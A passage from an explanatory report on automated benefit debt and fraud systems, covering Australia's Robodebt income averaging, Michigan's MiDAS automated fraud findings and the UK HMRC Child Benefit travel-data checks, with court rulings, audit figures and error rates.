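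The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, was more independent. Its members repeatedly cancelled debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Clarke and colleagues count ten such decisions before March 2017. The department obeyed the tribunal in each case, obtained other evidence, and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not ask Social Services to consider appeals. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients couldn't easily learn of them.

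In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The opinion was never finalised, and nobody acted on it.

### The Federal Court

Two recipients' cases ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish that the applicant owed anything. Instead of defending the method in court, the department chose to recalculate her debt from better evidence, which it could evidently obtain, in the hope that a result of nil would end the case.

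In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave his opinion that averaged tax data could not support a debt unless further evidence showed that the person had earned a consistent income over precisely the period the employer had declared. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on this data. Later that month the government conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court made orders by consent that there had been no adequate basis for her debt. The government also accepted that it had acted unlawfully in adding the 10% penalty and taking her tax refund.

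In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) approved a later class action settlement and declared a debt decision invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant rate. The court did not ban averaging as such, so an office may still use an average for a salaried worker if payslips show that the salary was steady.

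Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, and the government had recovered about A$751 million of that from 381,000 people. The University of Sydney (2023) uses a wider count of 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people. The department had sent about 306,000 of those debts to private debt collectors. These figures don't show how many people owed nothing. Some had been overpaid, but the department had not established who or by how much.

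### Compensation and the final bill

In 2020 the government agreed to refund what people had repaid and to cancel the remaining debts. The first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added A$112 million. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half the recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

Murphy had found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought incompetence was the more likely explanation. Evidence that emerged at the Royal Commission reopened the question. On 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new agreement. The agreement also covered a claim for misfeasance in public office, meaning a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. It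 lets people claim for psychiatric illness caused by the death of a relative or other person who had been pursued for a debt. Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to Robodebt demands.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share A$475 million. After the litigation funder's A$35 million commission, that is an average of about A$3,500 each. In September the government announced a bill to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should receive the money before the end of 2026.

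| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings expected from the 2015 package over five years | 1,700 |
| Recovered through averaged debts | about 751 |
| Refunded | 746 |
| Costs to government agencies | 971 |
| 2021 settlement | 112 |
| Royal Commission | 30 |
| 2026 settlement, including legal and administration costs | up to 548.5 |

The refunds returned nearly all the money that averaging had brought in, so the agencies gained very little from the A$971 million they spent. Estimates of the total loss vary with what they include. Clarke and colleagues put the net cost at about A$3 billion, while SBS News reports more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme may also have recovered some overpayments that it could prove, but Money magazine notes that nobody knows whether these came close to the cost of collecting them.

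### The Royal Commission and the law since

Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, delivered her report in July 2023. She called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" for deciding what people were entitled to. In her account, the most important change from earlier practice was that the department treated employers' tax data as its primary source and acted on it without confirmation from either the employer or the recipient.

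The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government take legal advice on the whole exchange of data between the tax office and the benefits agency, and document every step of each matching programme. It also proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

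Other recommendations address particular failures of Robodebt. The agency should not pursue a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it, and the tribunal's successor should publish first-level decisions with significant legal conclusions. Officials should record the assumptions and data behind any forecast of savings from a compliance measure. But no recommendation creates a general duty, like the one in the American clause, to verify a match before acting on it. The nearest equivalent for Australian benefit debts is the Federal Court's declaration, which concerns only averaged income.

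The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, outright or in principle, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the government has carried out the changes to budget procedure and to how agencies answer the Ombudsman. The framework for automated decisions has taken longer. In mid-2026, three years after the report, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described a federal move led by the Attorney-General.

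The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people whom Holmes had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The commission referred nobody for prosecution, because witnesses' key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

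## MiDAS: automated fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for benefits in October 2013. Robodebt generated false debts, but MiDAS also generated findings that people had lied to get the money. Until August 2015, it could flag a claimant, record a finding of fraud, add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment and start collecting the money, all without an employee looking at the case.

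The agency had reasons to want such a system. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around the same time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

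### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

Five claimants later sued agency officials and software contractors in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. A December 2020 opinion in the case, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

MiDAS looked for disagreements between employers' reports and what claimants had told the agency. Some were about wages. In others, an employer said a worker had quit, but the worker had claimed benefits for being laid off. If the agency had only a total for a three-month quarter, it could spread the wages evenly over the weeks, much as Australia averaged annual pay over fortnights. One of the five, Khadija Cole, got a notice that she had earned $733.45 every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014.

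The software then issued a multiple-choice questionnaire by post or through the claimant's online account. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's "logic tree", a fixed set of if-then rules, produced a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain choices on the form also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.

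The claimant then received a demand for the overpayment plus the penalty. Cole's bill listed 13 weekly overpayments of $362, totaling $4,706, and a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS added interest and arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to hand over the person's refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

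### Why a match cannot show that someone lied

A fraud finding combines two claims: that the claimant received money she wasn't entitled to because of a wrong or missing statement, and that she knew the statement was wrong. Records can establish the overpayment if they cover the same weeks, but they don't show what she knew.

A claimant who reports $200 for a week in which her employer paid her $300 may have lied. She may also have misread the form and reported her take-home pay, or left out a shift that she expected to be paid for later. The database would contain the same two numbers in each case, so a more accurate match would make the agency surer of the $100 difference but not of its cause. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, admitted that she had reported the wrong amount but said it was a mistake.

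To find out whether a claimant lied, someone has to look at different evidence, such as the wording of the question, her explanation, and whether she made the same error every week or corrected it when she noticed. A person who works full-time for five months and reports no earnings in any week can't easily claim it was a mistake. But according to the court, MiDAS had no programming to determine whether a claimant intended to mislead.

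The agency's rules treated a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as evidence of fraud. A missing reply is evidence of fraud only if dishonest claimants are more likely than honest ones to ignore the questionnaire. If 60% of each group ignore it, a missing reply multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.6/0.6, or one, so the odds don't change. Many people in both groups had found work and stopped reading messages from an agency that no longer paid them.

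MiDAS accused some claimants of fraud when they had no apparent motive for it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes the case of Robert Kester, a landscaping worker. He accurately told the agency that he had quit his job, which is normally a reason to refuse benefits. The agency refused them, and MiDAS still found fraud. Another claimant, Gregory Saltzman, forgot to register for work, but the agency paid him for months and then accused him of fraud. The judge who threw out the finding pointed out that failing to register doesn't improve anyone's chances of getting benefits.

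### Unread questions and unreadable replies

The questionnaires often arrived long after the benefits had stopped. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, last drew benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she hadn't answered. She had received an email telling her to check the account, but nothing in it indicated that the message was important.

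Michelle Davison had moved, and the post office returned one of her notices as undeliverable in November 2014. In December she phoned the agency with her new address, but it never sent the questionnaire again, and in January it issued another fraud finding.

The claimants were partly to blame for missing the agency's messages. Davison had certified that she knew she had to report changes of address, and Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails. That might justify deciding their eligibility without hearing from them, but it doesn't show that they had lied a year or two earlier.

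The agency's new questionnaire made the problem worse. Unlike the previous one, it didn't give people facts about the suspected fraud or warn them that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, although a consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended making the wording clearer. The agency then announced its decision in two different notices with the same title and form number, and didn't mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason.

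Some people responded, but MiDAS couldn't read their replies. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, but it went into a separate document system that MiDAS couldn't access. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015. Other records seem to have gone missing when the agency moved its data from a 30-year-old mainframe. CSG reported in May 2014 that the original documents for older wage cases were often no longer available. By then, judges had begun to blame MiDAS, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic decisions.

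### How many findings were wrong

According to Michigan Public's *State review*, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and the state found that 93% of those it re-examined were wrong. The 93% refers to about 22,000 findings, according to the summary of the federal appeals ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2019). The computer had decided these cases by itself, so the rate can't be applied to all 53,633.

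Another widely quoted figure comes from the Auditor General. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports that judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them on appeal, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. The other 92% includes cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, as well as those they reversed or dismissed. People who appeal also aren't a random sample of those accused, so 8% is a poor estimate of the share of all fraud findings that were right.

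The fullest count appeared in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body. The review covered every case from the period in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
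|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

The state refunded $20.8 million. It also dropped criminal charges against 186 of the accused, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still have owed money. The Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the 93% and 85% figures greatly overstate how often the underlying flag was wrong, and MiDAS was finding a good deal of money that the state could properly ask people to repay. But someone who should have repaid $1,000 because of an honest mistake could get a bill for $5,000 and a record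 of fraud.

### Investigators with the same information

Human review may not explain the drop from 85% to 44%. The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, and those it referred may have included more real fraud to begin with. Even among the referred cases, more than two in five findings were overturned on later review.

Human involvement also varied. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases outside the fully automated group as involving both staff and contact with the claimant. The court records show that staff involvement could be slight. In both of Cole's cases, an employee opened the file, and then automatic processing, labeled "batch", moved it from pending to closed within seconds. Employees who made the decision themselves could use the same logic trees as the software,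 which required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't replied.

An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases with some staff involvement:

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
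| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| The hearing system had returned the case | 0.5% |

The averaging cases explain why an extra reader made so little difference. An investigator can't tell from a quarterly total which weeks a person worked, however carefully she reads it. That takes a weekly breakdown from the employer, which the agency said was often difficult to get. During the review, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a breakdown. Some of those people may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had never had evidence of it.

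By contrast, 22.5% of the reversals came from information the original decision-maker didn't have, because nobody had reached the claimant or the information arrived late. In these cases, waiting or calling again would have helped.

The planned procedure also made it easier for examiners to accept the system's recommendations than to reject them. CSG had advised the agency to have examiners review the recommended decisions and to require a manager's approval only when an examiner disagreed.

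After August 2015 the agency required trained staff to make every fraud decision. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented accused claimants, said this hadn't solved the problem. He told Michigan Public, in *Rep. Levin*, that his side had seen dozens of hearings at which the employee who had signed the finding admitted seeing no basis for fraud. Philo opposed the agency, and his cases came from people who had chosen to fight the findings.

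### The state's defence

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014 to January 2017, testified that MiDAS had an occasional "hiccup" but worked as intended. A 2021 opinion from the same federal court, also titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, records her argument that nobody had used automatic decisions in this way before and that her staff had no reason to think federal rules forbade them. She switched off the automatic decisions after employees warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

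In September 2015, a US Department of Labor administrator told Moffett-Massey that a fraud decision required a complete investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make that decision. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had spent countless hours searching the manuals and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

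Her point about novelty has some merit, but the basic duty wasn't new. Judge David Lawson noted that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. Stephen Geskey, the agency's policy director, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his superiors ignored him.

Critics also suspected a financial motive. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the 93% review, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Wanda Stokes, who became head of the Talent Investment Agency in 2016, apologised in an interview with the Associated Press (2017) and suggested lawmakers consider cutting the penalties, which she called the highest in the country.

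The state was right that paying without enough checks is also expensive. A later audit, reported in WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023), found that the agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some to people in prison. Matching claims to prison records works well for those cases because being in prison itself disqualifies a person. The agency needs to confirm that it has the right prisoner and dates, but it can stop the payments without deciding whether anyone lied.

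### Zynda, Bauserman and Cahoo

*Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal suit by several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, was the first case to change the agency's practice. In a court-approved settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists further commitments to mail fraud decisions as well as email them, hold off collecting while an appeal was pending, and obtain wage records that showed the week in which someone earned the money. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

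*Bauserman* concerned compensation. Grant Bauserman had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014, and in December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910. He appealed on time and sent in information, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that claimants could also seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution, since no other law gave them an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have kept the test that Michigan courts already used and denied damages under it. The court assumed that the claimants' allegations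 were true and left them to be proved at trial, but no trial took place. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each.

*Cahoo*, the case of the five claimants, went less well for them. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit allowed their due-process claim to proceed, on the basis that officials should have known they had to offer a hearing before taking people's benefits or refunds. The evidence then narrowed the case. Lawson dismissed the claim of Hyon Pak, who had explained himself in writing on the older forms. An employee had decided his case with that information and an earlier fraud finding available to her, and Lawson held that this was enough process. (By then the agency had already reversed its fraud findings against Pak, after allowing him another appeal.)

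The other four lost their case against Moffett-Massey and Geskey in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The judges observed that all four had stopped drawing benefits before MiDAS flagged them, and that the state had sent notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money. No earlier case clearly established that this was unlawful, so the two officials had immunity. The court expressly did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

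The contractors' defences were less successful. FAST Enterprises, which configured most of MiDAS, argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. The agency did control the logic trees, but Lawson rejected the argument, partly because FAST had agreed to make sure its letter templates complied with the law. CSG said it had only given advice, but it had advised the agency to spread earnings across weeks, which Lawson called "falsified evidence", and to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. He ruled in 2021 that there was enough evidence against both companies for a trial on causation. He did not find either liable, and the claims were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2023.

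### The replacement system

The agency kept using MiDAS for another decade with staff making the fraud decisions. It hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a successor, which Carr reported was due by 2025. The benefits side of the new system, MiUI, opened on November 9, 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want it to automate routine work so staff can give more attention to complicated claims.

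That division of labour is sensible if a disputed fraud flag counts as complicated. Claimants can no longer file a new claim by phone, so more of them will depend on online accounts like the one where Cahoo's questionnaire sat unread. The ban on fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy applies whichever software the agency uses.

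## UK Child Benefit: what happened when a payroll check was removed

HMRC stopped Maria's Child Benefit in 2025 under a scheme whose 2024 pilot had included a check of payroll records that would probably have cleared her. HMRC moved that check to the end of the process when it expanded the scheme. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published figures for both the pilot and the expanded scheme in June 2026. These allow an imperfect comparison of the same match with and without an early check of other evidence.

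### Why HMRC wanted travel data

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but once HMRC has accepted a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. A parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC estimated overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million, or 2% of spending, and claimants moving abroad was among the most common causes.

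HMRC began discussing travel data with the Home Office in 2021. The data comes from airlines and shows only who intended to travel. The UK doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals isn't available on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The Home Office matched Child Benefit claims to the airline records and flagged anyone who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Because the match covered only flights, a family who flew to France and came home by ferry could look as if they had never returned. The Home Office advised HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries.

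### The 2024 pilot

HMRC and the Home Office shared the data under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot. For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants' records and got back 4,262 apparent absences. HMRC removed 79 of these after basic checks, for instance because the claimant had died or was a government employee posted overseas.

Experienced compliance staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They removed another 527 people, about 12% of the original matches, who seemed to have kept a job in the UK during or after the supposed absence. This took some judgement, because a payment in the system might be a pension, which people can draw abroad, or wages from an international employer. Company directors can also be on a British payroll without living in the country.

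HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC took this as support for suspending payments first. But the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible people, even with the payroll check in place.

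The initial results had looked even better. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) summarises a letter in which HMRC said it had found non-compliance in nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. Roughly one in seven of the people HMRC first judged ineligible therefore had to appeal to get their benefit back. Reversing that many findings would reduce "nearly three-quarters" to a little over 60%, so the two accounts are consistent.

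### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025 to plan a much larger version of the scheme, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the payroll check from before the enquiry to the end of it. HMRC had intended to use experienced tax credits staff, but they weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, said the aim was to streamline the operation. Staff had wrongly judged that checking later would make no material difference.

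Their reasoning makes sense if only the final decision matters, because checking payroll records in November clears the same people as checking them in August. But HMRC suspended payments at the start of an enquiry, so a parent with a British job would now lose the money first and get it back later.

The workshop also introduced a new letter for people who had flown to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some claimants living there are still entitled to Child Benefit under the treaty on Britain's exit from the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The letter was 14 pages and had 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC sent it to everyone who had flown to those countries, whatever their nationality, without testing it or consulting its customer-service specialists.

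The remaining change was unplanned. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout used data from the previous five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before. The longer period could bring in people who had lived abroad and since returned, as well as people who had taken a holiday long before, like Mark Toal. It also made absurd flags more likely for parents whose supposed absence came before their child was born. HMRC could have dismissed those flags using the birth dates in its own files.

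### The change that HMRC didn't report

A cross-government board, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, oversees data sharing under the Digital Economy Act. HMRC presented the pilot's results to the board in April 2025 and asked in June to make the arrangement permanent. It did not mention that staff had decided in May to move the payroll check. The Digital Economy Act register's *HMRC ‘Customer Abroad’* (2025) gives 21 July as the start date of the permanent arrangement. The board had therefore recommended the expansion based on results from a process that HMRC no longer planned to use.

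The rules required HMRC to report variations during the pilot, but not changes made afterwards. HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter because staff carried it out after the Home Office had shared the data. This is a reasonable reading of the board's remit, which covers whether sharing is lawful and proportionate, not how a department runs its enquiries. Yet the check was one reason the pilot's results looked proportionate. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it now asks departments every year to declare any variations.

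In December 2025, HMRC's internal audit found that no single senior official had been responsible for the scheme. Nobody had formally assessed the risks of moving the check, and HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff had felt empowered to make the decision themselves. Change control, the practice of reviewing a process again after altering it, would have given someone a reason to ask what the payroll check had been for.

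### From 2,000 enquiries to 23,794 suspensions

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of the rollout. It began expanding the rollout rapidly in mid-September, when it had closed only about one in eight of those enquiries. It therefore had few results from the new process to show how often the flags were wrong.

The first clear warning was a rise in calls from claimants, from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. By then, journalists and MPs were also raising cases. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it opened another 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most of any week. It stopped at the end of the month, by which time it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and had about 14,700 more matches waiting.

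Some of these people had never left the country. The Detail describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, and others who booked business trips but changed their plans without cancelling the outward flight.

HMRC then trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler version of the payroll check. By mid-November, HMRC had automatically restored 5,327 payments. The staffing problem that had led HMRC to move the check could evidently be solved within weeks, at least for the simpler version.

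HMRC also apologised, gave claimants another four weeks to reply and let them confirm by telephone, without documents, that they were eligible. It backdated the payments it restored, so eligible families eventually got all their money. But it couldn't tell the auditors how long, on average, those families had gone without payments. It had finished 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

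### How often the flags were right

The pilot's 61% excludes people the payroll check had already cleared, whereas the rollout's enquiries included them. To compare the two stages fairly, the National Audit Office counted all the matches HMRC investigated, as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
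| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended, then restored | 1,411 | 14,156 |

The National Audit Office's press release gives a figure of over 8,000 wrongly suspended claimants, which evidently refers to the 8,829 and leaves out the people cleared by payroll checks. Including them brings the total to 14,156, or 59% of everyone whose payments HMRC stopped.

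If HMRC had run even the simpler payroll check before suspending anyone, the 5,327 people it later cleared would have kept their money, and there would have been 38% fewer mistaken suspensions. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, because payroll records didn't clear them and HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. Moving the check made the scheme considerably worse, but stopping payments on an unconfirmed flag did more harm. The figure of 5,327 may not be exact, because HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by the later payroll check from those who had sent evidence, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Dan Tomlinson, 2026, *Child Benefit*).

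### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

Moving the payroll check cannot by itself explain why the share of ineligible matches fell from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include people cleared by payroll records. The timing of the check affects whether eligible people lose money in the meantime, but not how many of those flagged are eligible.

HMRC initially explained that it had let claimants in the rollout confirm their eligibility by telephone. It added that the later payroll check was less thorough than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. The National Audit Office thought the telephone option had probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the 14,156 people whose payments were restored may in fact have left the country. The pilot probably erred in the opposite direction, since its stricter process produced findings that HMRC later had to reverse.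 The five-year search period may also have contributed by flagging people who had moved back to the UK.

Northern Ireland received much of the press attention but accounts for little of the gap. In a September letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reported that 744 of the 826 people investigated there (90%) were eligible. That is a very poor result for a fraud check, but those cases made up only 3.5% of the rollout. Excluding them raises the overall share of ineligible claimants by about one percentage point.

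Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to expose the problem. A sample of 140 is enough to reveal a 90% error rate if someone examines the Northern Ireland cases separately. But the pilot's payroll check may have hidden the problem by clearing many commuters and holidaymakers before HMRC contacted them.

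### Early results and unanswered letters

HMRC's interim figures were misleading for months. In January 2026 Marks told the committee that HMRC had confirmed 71% of the claimants as eligible and 5% as non-compliant, though he expected the non-compliant share to end up between 30% and 50%. By March the totals were about 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises his March letter, attributes part of the revision to recording errors. HMRC had counted some matches that it had assessed but never opened as enquiries.

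Timing also distorted the early results, because people who still live in the UK tend to reply quickly, while people who have left may not reply at all. In Marks's corrected figures, HMRC had found only 8% of the closed cases ineligible by the end of December, but 41% by the end of February. The number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 to 9,600 in those two months. Marks had said in January that the people whose cases were still open hadn't answered calls or letters, so HMRC deemed them to have left. Much of the final percentage therefore seems to depend on people not having replied.

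A parent's silence after payments stop may be fairly good evidence that they are ineligible. Unlike the former claimants who missed Michigan's questionnaires, a parent who relies on Child Benefit will probably notice when it stops. An internal HMRC document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* gave this as a reason for suspending payments, which it described as "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Later figures give HMRC some support, since the number of people it considered ineligible fell by only about 300 between March and late July while it reconsidered cases at claimants' request.

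Suspending payments made a failure to reply better evidence about eligibility, but it also left eligible families without the money. HMRC could have sent a letter first and suspended payments only if nobody replied. That would have prompted the same response from people who ignored the letter, without interrupting payments to those who answered it.

### Staff suspended each payment by hand

HMRC told the auditors that an employee, not an automated system, made every decision to open an enquiry, suspend payments or end someone's eligibility. It said employees followed guidance and allowed for circumstances such as a request for more time. On that account, the special rules in UK data protection law for significant decisions made by a computer alone would not have applied.

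The employee who suspended a payment had the travel match and the results of a few basic checks, but no longer had the payroll evidence. Like Michigan's investigators, even a conscientious employee could not identify the mistakes. Once staff had the payroll records, they cleared thousands of people within weeks. An HMRC employee already approved each suspension, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing.

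### The savings

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. At 2026–27 rates a family with one child receives about £1,400 a year, so the estimate evidently covers several years of payments per family. It depends partly on how long HMRC thinks people would otherwise have kept claiming.

HMRC projected from the pilot that the scheme would save £366 million over five years. It expected the scheme and some smaller projects together to save about £14 for every £1 it spent. The government usually requires at least £3 from work of this kind, so the scheme would still meet that requirement if it saved only a third as much for the same cost. The ratio doesn't include the hours that eligible parents spent collecting bank statements and doctors' letters, and HMRC has yet to add the cost of correcting its mistakes.

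Before the rollout, HMRC expected that the eligible people affected would make up less than 1% of recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". It argued that the alternative was to ask every family to reconfirm its eligibility from time to time. This is a strong argument for using a match to choose whom to contact, since most families hear nothing, but a much weaker one for stopping payments before the families contacted have had a chance to reply.

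### The redesign and its results

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. HMRC also excludes several other groups before contacting anyone, including people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the apparent absence. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records in the match.

HMRC no longer stops payments when it sends the first letter. Claimants have a month to reply, and if they don't, HMRC suspends the payments and waits another month before deciding. HMRC has also shortened the forms and no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, although it still asks for bank statements and travel documents.

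HMRC cannot use payroll records to clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits, and The Detail reports that these groups make up most cases. The month's notice is their main protection. One advice organisation called it "quite a tight turnaround", because letters from HMRC can take weeks to arrive. Another asked HMRC to check whether people had travelled at all, and the new form has an option for those who did not travel as planned.

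HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every one. In the second half of April, HMRC increased this to 100 a week. According to Marks, it had opened almost 4,100 by 27 July, an average of nearly 200 a week, so the pace must have increased considerably. HMRC has since ended the extra monitoring and now runs the scheme as part of its normal work.

Of the roughly 650 new cases that HMRC had closed by that date, almost half were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The payroll check alone would produce about this much improvement, since 49% of the matches in the first rollout were ineligible when the 5,327 people it cleared are excluded. But the closed cases are only about a sixth of the new enquiries, and the final share could be higher if people who have left the UK are again the slowest to reply. The number of eligible people who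 have had payments suspended under the new process would be a better measure of the redesign, but Marks does not give it.

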